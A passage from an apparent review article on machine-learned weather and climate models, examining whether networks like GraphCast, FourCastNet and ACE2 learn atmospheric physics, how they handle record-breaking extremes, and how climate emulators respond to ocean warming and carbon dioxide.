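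In another experiment, they warmed the air around Indonesia by a tenth of a degree a day. Nearby winds formed the pattern that theory predicts, and over the next 20 days a train of waves spread into the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. A disturbance off the coast of Asia grew into a realistic winter storm with fronts, but the same experiment in summer produced much weaker storms.

In the last experiment, Hakim and Masanam added areas of low pressure to the tropical Atlantic. These grew into hurricanes only if the pressure was at least about 5 hectopascals below normal, and one that would otherwise have strengthened rapidly instead decayed when all the water vapour was removed. This is consistent with condensing vapour powering real hurricanes, but a learned correlation could produce the same result, because dry air and the absence of hurricanes also go together in the record. The result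 of the wind experiment is harder to explain by correlation, because the record contains few examples of such an unbalanced state. Hakim and Masanam compared all four results with theory and earlier studies, but did not run a physics-based model from the same states.

In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) compared a learned model with a physics-based one. They studied Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010. Using a successor to FourCastNet, they mapped how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. The maps looked remarkably similar to those an earlier study had made with a physics-based model. In both sets, the winds depended most on a narrow band of moist air stretching towards Portugal. Changing the starting state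 based on the maps strengthened the storm, and the opposite change weakened it. The same changes made 20 degrees further west had little or no effect.

The learned model was also unphysical in some ways. Its forecast depended on conditions high in the atmosphere, though the researchers knew of no physical reason why it should, and it relied too heavily on the heights of the pressure surfaces. Changes to the starting state affected the pressure at sea level less than in the physics-based model. Xynthia was in the training data but made up only 0.01% of the examples, so the network is unlikely to have memorised it.

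### Balance and conservation

In a physics-based model, the equations tie wind, pressure and temperature together. A purely learned model has no such equations, so it keeps these quantities consistent only as far as training has taught it to. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency in ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. The table gives the average gain or loss of dry air, water and energy over the ten days, with water and energy measured relative to the trend in ERA5. The last column shows how much further the wind is from balance with the pressure pattern on day ten than it is in ERA5.

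| Model | Dry air, % per day | Water, % per day | Energy, % per day | Extra wind imbalance, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | +0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.010 | 0.2 |
| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | −0.0001 | +0.02 | +0.003 | −0.5 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | −0.002 | 2.1 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | −0.018 | 1.8 |
| FuXi | – | – | – | 28.8 |

GraphCast loses about 160 billion tonnes of dry air a day, a tiny fraction of the atmosphere's roughly five million billion tonnes. This would hardly matter in a ten-day forecast, but it would in a simulation of centuries. The physics-based model has faults too, and it drifted further from ERA5's energy trend than GraphCast did. FuXi, a Chinese learned model, clearly failed, because its winds had largely stopped matching its pressure patterns by day ten.

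The learned models can also be too well balanced. In the real atmosphere and in ERA5, the pressure and temperature of a column of air never match perfectly, but in the learned forecasts this mismatch shrank below ERA5's level, probably because the networks had smoothed away the small features that cause it. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a related problem in hurricanes, where learned models generate storms that look convincing but break the expected relationship between wind and pressure near the centre.

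Passing these checks would not be enough in any case. A forecast in which the weather never changed would conserve air, water and energy perfectly, and its winds would stay as balanced as they were at the start. In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) point out that many different rules can satisfy the same physical constraints. They therefore tested whether the atmosphere changes in the right way in learned models.

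Their test case was the circulation around the Arctic in the lower stratosphere. In 46 winters of ERA5 data, they found 672 combinations of earlier conditions, such as the strength of large waves rising from below, that helped predict whether this circulation would strengthen or weaken over the next ten days. They then ran three learned models from the same dates. FengWu had the smallest temperature and wind errors throughout, but by day ten its circulation departed furthest from the expected behaviour. Pangu-Weather reproduced that behaviour best from day four onwards, although its temperature errors on days six to ten were about a quarter larger than FengWu's. The patterns are statistical and may not reflect causes. Some also depend on up to a month of earlier weather, which the models do not receive, so a model that fails to reproduce them has not necessarily learned the wrong dynamics.

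*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and physical structure. Two forecasts of tropical cyclone Meari differed by at most 10% on each of 15 standard error measures, but their scores for reproducing the storm's physical structure differed by 9.5 points out of 100.

### Looking inside the networks

Researchers have also begun to examine the internal calculations of weather models. GraphCast represents the weather at each point of an internal mesh as a long list of numbers, few of which are meaningful on their own. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Some patterns correspond to recognisable physical features. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse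 Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) relates one pattern in GraphCast's eighth layer to the position, strength and pressure structure of cyclones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) links internal patterns to humidity and to large atmospheric waves in the middle latitudes.

Another method turns the network's internal state into a weather map partway through the calculation, using the part of the network that normally produces the final forecast. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) explains that this works only if the internal numbers keep the same meaning from layer to layer, or if a simple translation can restore it. Such a translation appears to work, but the paper says its evidence is not conclusive.

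A pattern that becomes active over hurricanes shows that the network represents hurricanes, but not what rule it uses to move or strengthen them. The patterns can also mislead, because a standard sparse autoencoder may merge several physical mechanisms into one, as *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) points out. A better test of whether the network uses a pattern is to alter the pattern and see whether the forecast changes as it should according to physics.

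### Learned dynamics or learned sequences

Pangu-Weather must have learned a rule for how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Hakim and Masanam's disturbances gave it starting states unlike any in its training data, so it could not have produced its responses by replaying sequences from the record. The rule must also work at least some distance from the training states. It is approximate, because the learned models lose air, create water and let winds drift out of balance. FengWu shows that a more accurate forecast does not guarantee a more faithful rule.

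None of this requires the networks to contain physical laws in a form that could be used to answer other questions. A physics-based model can simulate the weather on an Earth that rotates twice as fast if someone changes one number in the program, but Pangu-Weather has no such number. In its forecasts, the wind turns at about the right rate for the Earth's actual rotation. But the rotation never changed during training, so nothing in training pushed the network to represent it separately from other constants.

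## Weather more extreme than anything in the training data

Weather breaks records somewhere every year, so learned models have to forecast conditions outside their training data. Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for an extreme that is physically possible but absent from the record. Gray swans can do enormous damage, and climate change is making some of them more likely. Researchers have tested networks on such extremes by leaving strong storms out of the training data and by checking forecasts of real record-breaking weather.

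### Hiding strong hurricanes from a network

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, one of the first learned weather models, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they deleted every global weather map on which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. A lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and in ERA5 this limit roughly marks a Category 3 hurricane. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version, for which they deleted a quarter of the maps at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version from different random starting values.

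They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. The control did about as well as a network trained on everything, and both forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well but slightly underestimated it. The network trained without strong hurricanes forecast strengthening for about a day. The forecast strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hectopascals, the limit of the network's tropical training data, and the pressure barely fell below 980. When the network started from a storm already past the limit, it forecast that the storm would weaken. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day, but every forecast from this network showed Lee weakening at first, and the forecast pressure stayed above 980 for all five days.

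The usual scores would not have revealed the problem, because the same network was as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker hurricanes and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms.

The network's training data included pressures below 988 hectopascals in winter storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help, probably because hurricanes and winter storms work differently. Strong hurricanes from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, the network still forecast strengthening for all 13 western Pacific storms in the test, and for 3 of them it did about as well as the network trained on everything.

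This is good evidence about the cause of the failure, because the networks differed only in their training data. But the test was harder than most real forecasts, because the network had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5 with no examples in between, whereas the next record hurricane may be only slightly stronger than the last. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness because those models learn in the same way, but tested only FourCastNet.

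### Dubai's 2024 rainfall

On 16 April 2024 Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, which averages rainfall over larger areas, the peak around Dubai was 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The highest value there in the training data was 33 millimetres, yet GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

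Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, consider two explanations. The networks might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have applied what they had learned from equally heavy storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. The networks had plenty of similar storms to learn from elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, which had produced up to 126 millimetres in 12 hours.

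To test this, the team trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres in 12 hours and left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for April 2024 then fell to just over 30 millimetres. It still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, and its global scores hardly changed.

GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai therefore depends on storms in other places. The experiment is weaker evidence that GraphCast could not have extrapolated, because the altered data contained false examples. The network learned from them that a storm carrying this much moisture produces only 30 millimetres of rain, so even a network able to extrapolate would have learned to forecast less rain. Deleting the heavy storms and retraining from scratch would be a better test, but retraining GraphCast would take a great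 deal of computation.

A learned model can forecast too little rain even when its training data include heavy storms elsewhere. FuXi's five-day forecast for Dubai peaked at about 25 millimetres. GraphCast also underpredicted the five heaviest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023. Each produced at least 90 millimetres in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60, even though its training data included heavier storms. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to blurring, which worsens with lead time. FuXi's one-day forecast for Dubai reached 44 millimetres. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm well, so the storm was not a special success for learned models.

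### Record heat, cold and wind

We can't judge how often learned models fail from individual storms, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, examined every heat, cold and wind record set on land outside Antarctica in 2018 and 2020. A value counted as a record if it was hotter, colder or windier than anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same point and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

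Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all of 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors. HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the event exceeded the old record, as if there were a soft cap near each place's previous extreme, while HRES's errors grew much less.

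Most of these events were probably more familiar to the networks than a Category 5 storm was to the altered FourCastNet. A record temperature for January may be normal at the same place in April, or normal in January a few hundred kilometres further south. If the networks could always transfer what they had learned from other places, they should have forecast many of these records well. Missing examples cannot be the only explanation, because the operational version of GraphCast did worse than HRES even though it had trained on ECMWF's estimates of the weather for 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

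### Why learned models fall short, and where equations help

Training reduces a network's average error over the whole archive. Rare events hardly affect that average, and events missing from the archive don't affect it at all. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations. If errors were equally large everywhere, halving them inside cyclones would reduce the average error by only 0.25%.

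Training a network to minimise squared error also makes it understate record extremes, because the average of the possible outcomes has the lowest expected squared error. If the same weather on Monday leads to 38 degrees on Thursday nine times out of ten, and to a record 42 degrees the tenth time, the forecast that minimises this error is 38.4 degrees. On the record day it is 3.6 degrees too low, even if the network has learned the odds perfectly.

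A physics-based model has equations that apply beyond the range of past weather, while a network has only a function fitted to that weather. Near the centre of a hurricane, for example, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the centrifugal force, which is proportional to the square of the wind speed. If the pressure gradient is four times as steep at the same distance from the centre, the wind must be about twice as strong. A program that solves the equations of motion will apply this relationship to a storm stronger than any on record.

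*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple demonstration from 2019. Scher and Messori trained a network on every region of Lorenz's three-variable system, and it reproduced the system almost perfectly. When they left a region out of the training data, the network did very badly there.

The hurricane experiment gives a reason to doubt that building the missing physics into a network would solve the problem. Even the FourCastNet trained on all the storms broke the balance between wind and pressure within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the one trained without strong storms was not noticeably worse. The broken balance therefore does not explain why only the network trained without strong storms failed to forecast Category 5 storms.

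Physics-based models can also fail in extreme weather, where their parameterizations may no longer fit, as Lorenz warned. Messori and colleagues describe a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, when the temperature fell by 13.8 degrees in ten seconds. In forecasts made three to four days ahead, operational physics-based models moved the front too slowly, and learned models timed it better. The learned models may simply have moved it at the speed typical of past fronts. They also smoothed out the temperature drop. A physics-based simulation with a 600-metre grid represented the drop better, but it also moved the front too slowly.

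### Counting false alarms

Zhang and colleagues' main score counts errors only where a record actually occurred. This favours models that forecast records too often, because their false alarms don't count. The researchers acknowledged this problem, and HRES also did better in their other comparisons, including one limited to cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then examined the scoring more closely in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, testing HRES and three learned models on the weather of 2022. The table gives their results for heat records, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

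| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed fewer heat records partly because it forecast so many. On a score that includes false alarms, it did worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. But that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and a health service preparing for a heatwave might want misses penalised more. Biegert and colleagues also measured how much information the forecasts contained about coming records, separately from how well their values were calibrated. The models contained roughly the same amount, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind.

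Averaging alone can't explain why HRES did better on Zhang and colleagues' score. In the example of the hot Thursday, a single run of a perfect physics-based model would forecast 42 degrees one time in ten and 38 otherwise. Its root-mean-square error on record days would be 3.8 degrees, slightly worse than the average forecast's 3.6. For heat, HRES probably benefited from forecasting too many records. For cold and wind, it forecast about the right number in 2022 and still missed fewer than the learned models did, so their weakness there is harder to dismiss. The comparison somewhat favours HRES, though, because the reference data came from ECMWF's own physics-based system.

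### Newer models

The hurricane and record studies tested networks first released in 2022 and 2023, which give a single forecast. Newer probabilistic models can assign a small probability to record-breaking weather instead of averaging it out of the forecast. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble because they train on the same historical data.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared forecasts over land in 2022 from GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). For heat records three days ahead, GenCast's score was 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's and WeatherNext 2's was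 24% better.

Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. But a standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, so the equations were not the main reason it had missed so many records. Even after this correction, the learned models had better Brier scores.

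The result also depends on which data define a record. ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational estimates about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some times of day when scored against ERA5. The learned models again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 7% to 19%, though about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned models' ensembles. The study covers only temperature in one year, and Wessel and colleagues say it doesn't rule out limits on extrapolation.

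Hurricanes remain harder to forecast. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast storm locations better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. However, that model and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to ECMWF's estimates. The test included any storm that reached hurricane strength, so it is weak evidence of how the models handle storms stronger than any in the training data.

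Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of extreme weather and found only a handful that dealt explicitly with record-breaking events. Those few studies mostly favour physics-based models, but nearly all the learned models they tested give single forecasts. The newer results on heat weaken the case that learned models are generally worse at forecasting local records. They don't overturn the result of the hurricane experiment, because none of the retests removed extreme events from a newer model's training data.

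### Supplying the missing extremes

Developers can give rare storms extra weight in training so that they influence the network more. This can't help with storms that are missing from the archive. Physics-based models can simulate those, but extreme storms are rare in simulations too. Suppose a storm must pass through three stages to become extreme, with a one-in-ten chance at each. Producing one such storm would take 1,000 complete simulations on average. Researchers can instead run ten simulations through the first stage, make ten slightly different copies of the one that succeeds, and repeat this at the next stage. That takes about 30 partial simulations. Sun and colleagues suggest using a fast learned model to predict which simulations are worth copying, then adding the resulting storms to the network's training data.

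The hurricane experiment suggests this could work, since training on strong storms from another ocean improved the forecasts. The network would then learn about extremes from the equations, and would probably also reproduce the physics-based model's errors.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, simulate new storms by adjusting real ones. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but they made small changes to its starting state until it turned west towards the US coast in the model, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Such storms are useful for training only if the model that produces them is reliable outside the historical record.

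Larger ensembles can help with events that a network produces only rarely. If an outcome has a 1-in-500 chance, an ensemble of 50 forecasts has about a 10% chance of including it, compared with about 86% for an ensemble of 1,000. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the paper on Google's hurricane model, reports that its 1,000-member ensembles capture rare events better than 50-member ones.

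Forecasters can also combine the two kinds of model, using a learned model's skill with large-scale weather and a physics-based model's ability to simulate intense rain. Messori and colleagues describe a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China, in which a regional physics-based model took the surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather instead of the US global model. This extended useful forecasts of rainfall above 400 millimetres from three days ahead to 8.5, though the study covered only one event.

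### Rules that transfer between places but not to stronger storms

The hurricane experiment supports parts of both accounts of what learned models do. The network used strong hurricanes in one ocean to forecast similarly strong ones in another, which it could not have done by only memorising local sequences, so it had learned something more general about how hurricanes develop. But if it had learned a general law of how hurricanes strengthen, its forecasts should not have stalled near the lowest tropical pressure in its training data.

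The results best fit the idea that the networks learn approximate rules of motion and can apply them in new places, but only to the kinds and strengths of weather they were trained on. This explains why the altered FourCastNet could forecast the tracks of Category 5 storms but not their intensity. Ordinary large-scale winds can steer an extreme hurricane. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that trained models fail on unfamiliar data was right about the storms' intensity but wrong about their tracks.

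It isn't yet clear whether newer models have the same limit. Researchers could find out by training a probabilistic model such as GenCast on data without strong hurricanes and checking whether any of its ensemble members produce a realistic Category 5 hurricane.

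## Climates that differ from the training record

A record storm affects one region for a few days, while the weather elsewhere stays within the range of the training data. In a much warmer climate, the whole atmosphere would leave that range and stay outside it. Researchers would like to use learned models to study such climates because the models run fast, but studying them is a different task from forecasting.

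Weather forecasters predict what will happen on a particular day, while climate modellers predict statistics, such as how hot an average July will be or how often a river will flood. Two simulations whose starting states differ by one gust will soon have different weather, but their 30-year averages should be nearly the same. Rapid error growth therefore matters much less for climate, but small persistent errors matter much more. A model that adds a thousandth of a degree too much warmth at every six-hour step will be only 0.04 degrees too warm after ten days, but about 1.5 degrees too warm after a year.

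The conditions that produce the weather also change, and the record contains few examples of such changes. Beucler and colleagues point out that we have observed only one history of slow warming, in which the causes changed together. Landgrebe and Smith's worry about learning from a single history of a non-ergodic system is therefore more serious for climate than for next week's weather.

### Running a learned model for decades

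Many learned weather models become unrealistic or unstable if they run for more than a few months. An emulator built for climate has an extra input that helps to keep it on course:

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t), F(t))

Here x is the state of the atmosphere and F is the forcing, the conditions that researchers impose from outside, mainly sea surface temperature, sea ice extent and the amount of sunlight. At each step the network receives its own previous output for the atmosphere and the recorded values for the ocean. It receives no observed weather after the start, so it cannot reproduce the storms of a particular week. But in a year when the recorded ocean had an El Niño, it should produce the rainfall pattern typical of El Niño.

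The best-studied emulator of this kind is ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with 450 million parameters that divides the atmosphere into eight layers and takes six-hour steps. The network conserves the total mass of dry air exactly, which prevents a slow loss of mass like GraphCast's. It can simulate about 1,500 years in a day of computing. It generates tropical cyclones and the Madden–Julian Oscillation, and it reproduces the atmosphere's response to El Niño and the global temperature trends of the past 80 years. It ran stably for 1,000 simulated years when its developers repeated the same year of ocean temperatures.

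A model that makes good short forecasts doesn't necessarily simulate the climate well. ACE2's training score covers only a few hours of weather, so its developers also ran eight five-year simulations after each pass through the training data. Beucler and colleagues say the version with the lowest training error did not necessarily have the most accurate climate, and they recommend choosing between versions by their long simulations.

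Supplying the ocean temperatures also hides some mistakes, because the simulated winds cannot change the ocean. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) connects ACE2 to a physics-based ocean model, so that each affects the other. The combined model produced only very weak El Niño-like swings, apparently because the atmosphere reacted too weakly to changes in the tropical Pacific. SamudrACE, which connects ACE2 to a learned ocean model, did better after training on a 200-year simulation of the ocean and atmosphere together. Its El Niños are realistically strong but recur too regularly, about every three years.

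### Eight models and a uniformly warmer ocean

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) tests climate emulators under common rules. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models from six groups. The groups were to train their models only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, then use them to simulate the atmosphere from October 1978 to the end of 2024, given the recorded ocean temperatures and sea ice. The last ten years were the test period. The groups ran each model five times.

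The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises steadily, so a network could infer the date from it and memorise when individual events, such as the major El Niños, happened.

The emulators did well on most measures that stayed close to the record. Their average climates were typically closer to ERA5 than CM4's, although CM4, a US physics-based model, was not fitted to ERA5. Most also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño slightly better than CM4. The emulators' day-to-day variations were usually too weak, typically by 2% to 10%.

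Henn and colleagues then ran simulations with the whole ocean surface uniformly 2 or 4 degrees warmer than in the record. Nobody has observed such a world, so there is no exact answer to compare with. But physics-based models and theory both predict that the air over the sea warms about as much as the water and the air over land warms more. The table shows each model's response alongside how well that model captured the warming of the test decade.

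| Model | Method | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Equations for large-scale flow, network for the rest | Captured fairly well | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Network with six-hour steps | Captured fairly well | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Networks using daily averages | Captured fairly well | General warming, but no extra warming over land |
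| ACE2.1 | ACE2 without carbon dioxide | Too weak | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | Network that generates separate snapshots of the weather | Too weak | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |
| MD-1.5 | Network with monthly steps | Too weak | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |

The three models that simulated cooling over land were also the three that fell furthest short in 2015–2024, when the oceans were only slightly warmer than before. With so few models this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a modest test on recent years can give early warning of much larger errors.

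Some of the differences may come from how designers filled the land areas of the input map, where there is no sea surface temperature. cBottle-1.3 received a constant 290 kelvin (about 17 °C) there, even when the ocean warmed. DLESyM received values interpolated from the surrounding seas, which rose in the warming test, so part of its warming over land may have come directly from its input. Filling can't explain all the differences, because ArchesWeather also received constant values over land and did not cool there, while ACE2.1 cooled over land even though it needed no filling.

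### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The emulators also differed in how much past warming they simulated. In ERA5, the air over land warmed by 0.96 degrees between 1981 and 2014. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) found that 90% of the AIMIP runs fell between a cooling of 0.28 degrees and a warming of 1.18. The corresponding range for physics-based models given the recorded ocean temperatures was a warming of 0.63 to 1.06 degrees. All the AIMIP models had trained on data that included this warming.

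A close match to the training record can also be misleading. High above the equator, the winds switch between easterly and westerly in a cycle that lasts a little over two years. The cycle arises within the atmosphere, and ocean temperatures do not set its timing. cBottle-1.3 nevertheless reproduced it in the training years, 1980 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5 in every run. From 2015 to 2024 the correlation was −0.1. The network had evidently stored the sequence of past winds without learning what causes the cycle, and a researcher who checked only the training years would have missed this.

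The stratosphere has cooled in recent decades, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and changes in ozone. Most of the emulators also simulated this cooling, although they were given no information about either. They had probably learned that a warm ocean goes with a cold stratosphere, which was true throughout the training period. That rule would fail if carbon dioxide stopped rising while the ocean continued to warm.

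### Whether a physics-based core helps

NeuralGCM is the only hybrid in the comparison. Its core solves the equations for the large-scale flow, and a network replaces the parameterizations. Such a core should help with warming. A warmer sea makes the air above it warmer and moister, and winds carry that air over land. The equations for this transport hold at any temperature. A purely learned model has to infer from examples how heat gets from sea to land, and it can get the direction wrong, as ACE2.1 did.

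The results mostly agree with this. NeuralGCM has no model of the land surface, yet Baxter and colleagues found that its response to ocean temperatures was the most consistent with that of physics-based models. All of its runs closely followed the observed warming over land. It was also among the models closest to CM4 when the ocean was 4 degrees warmer.

Even with its core, NeuralGCM produces equatorial winds that vary without a regular cycle. In the upper air of the tropics, physics-based models warm almost twice as fast as ERA5. An earlier version of NeuralGCM avoided this error, but the version trained for AIMIP warmed faster and was closer to the physics-based models. Long-term trends can therefore differ noticeably between versions of the same hybrid. DLESyM also did well without such a core, so solving the equations is probably helpful but may not be necessary. To measure the benefit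 properly, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the core.

Beucler and colleagues suggest learning the parts of a hybrid model for which today's observations cover most of the conditions expected in a warmer world. A network can probably learn how snow behaves, because snow at different latitudes and altitudes already experiences most of those conditions. FourCastNet likewise learned about strong hurricanes in one ocean from those in another. But no place on Earth today has twice as much carbon dioxide as the rest, so CliMA, the hybrid model Beucler and colleagues use as an example, uses physical equations to calculate how greenhouse gases affect radiation.

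### Carbon dioxide as a clock

The original ACE2 did receive carbon dioxide as an input, and it reproduced the historical warming that ACE2.1 missed. To find out why, Baxter and colleagues ran it 37 times with the observed rise in carbon dioxide and 37 times with the concentration held constant, using the same ocean temperatures in both sets. With constant carbon dioxide, the warming over land disappeared. In physics-based models, by contrast, about two thirds of the warming over land remains when researchers hold carbon dioxide and other outside influences at their preindustrial levels and change only the ocean.

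A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that during the record the ocean warms by 0.5 degrees, carbon dioxide rises by a certain amount, and the land warms by 0.9 degrees. Three rules fit these numbers equally well:

| Warming over land due to the ocean | Warming over land due to carbon dioxide | Forecast for land if only the ocean warms, by 4 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
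| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | −2.4 |

More years of data will not show which rule is right as long as both causes rise together. The third rule forecasts that the land will cool when the ocean warms, a mistake ACE2 made in earlier warming tests.

Removing carbon dioxide from the inputs leaves the ocean as the only steadily changing influence, but ACE2.1 still underestimated the warming. The ocean's long-term trend is small compared with its changes between seasons and between years, so a network can get a good training score while making little use of the trend. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, tried to prevent this by hiding up to 20 of the network's 40-odd inputs at random during training, so that it had to learn several ways of estimating each quantity instead of relying too heavily on any one input. In 2015–2024, the model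 trained without hiding inputs underestimated the warming trend by 0.28 degrees per decade, and hiding them reduced the shortfall to 0.18. The training data still came only from ERA5, so the record contained more information about the response than the first network had used.

Schmidt argues that emulators are not yet real climate models because they have no climate sensitivity of their own, meaning the amount the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. A model that needs ocean temperature as an input cannot predict this warming, because the ocean's warming is a large part of it. Schmidt's point clearly applies to the AIMIP models, which do not take carbon dioxide as an input. It applies less well to newer versions of ACE, which can respond to carbon dioxide and simulate the warming of a simplified ocean.

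### Missing variables and simple linear models

A carbon dioxide concentration is a single number, so it is easy to add to a network's inputs, but other missing information is harder to supply. Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, tests the consequences of missing information in a toy climate with three interacting variables, one of them slow. The network learned from ten million time steps, so it did not lack data. When it received all three variables, it reproduced both their normal behaviour and their response to an outside push.

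Falasca then made the other two variables much faster and hid them. When a network represented them as random noise of constant strength, the slow variable's average returned to normal too slowly after a push, and the network did not reproduce the change in how widely that variable fluctuated. The results improved when the strength of the noise could depend on the state of the slow variable. They improved again when Falasca averaged the data over ten time steps, which removed much of the memory left by the hidden variables. But if researchers had recorded only one of the fast variables, no model of that variable alone could have given the right responses.

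Falasca also tried a linear model, in which twice the push produces twice the response. It is a useful baseline because the response to a small push is often nearly proportional to the push, even in a complicated system. In the version with all three variables visible, the linear model got the main features of the average response right, though the network was more accurate. It could not predict any change in variability. To see why, consider a single variable x with random noise W and a steady push F:

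dx = (−kx + F) dt + σ dW

The average of x settles at F/k, so doubling F doubles the change in the average. But the variance settles at σ²/2k, which does not depend on F. Such a model might correctly forecast that summers will become 2 degrees warmer on average, but it could not forecast that they will also become more variable.

Linear scaling may therefore be hard to beat for predicting average warming. Much larger models show similar behaviour. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) tested learned ocean models on a simulated climate from the middle of the Holocene, several thousand years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently. The models reproduced the geographical pattern of the upper ocean's response but underestimated its size. Adding up their separate responses to each change at the surface gave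 nearly the same result as applying all the changes together. An emulator that only matches the average change therefore does little that a much simpler method could not. It can improve on that method only through details such as extremes, variability and the sequence of weather.

### Training on climates that never happened

Physics-based models can generate data that separate the causes of warming when the record does not. As a first step, ACE2-SOM was trained on simulations of three climates from SHiELD, a US physics-based model, with carbon dioxide at its 1997 level, twice that level and four times that level. "SOM" stands for slab ocean model, which treats the ocean as a simple layer of water that warms or cools according to how much heat it receives. ACE2-SOM then correctly simulated a climate with three times the 1997 level, which was not in its training data.

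ACE2-SOM failed when carbon dioxide quadrupled abruptly. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warms slowly because the ocean takes years to heat up. In ACE2-SOM, it warmed almost fully within about 90 days, while the ocean below was still cool. None of the training simulations combined high carbon dioxide with a cool ocean.

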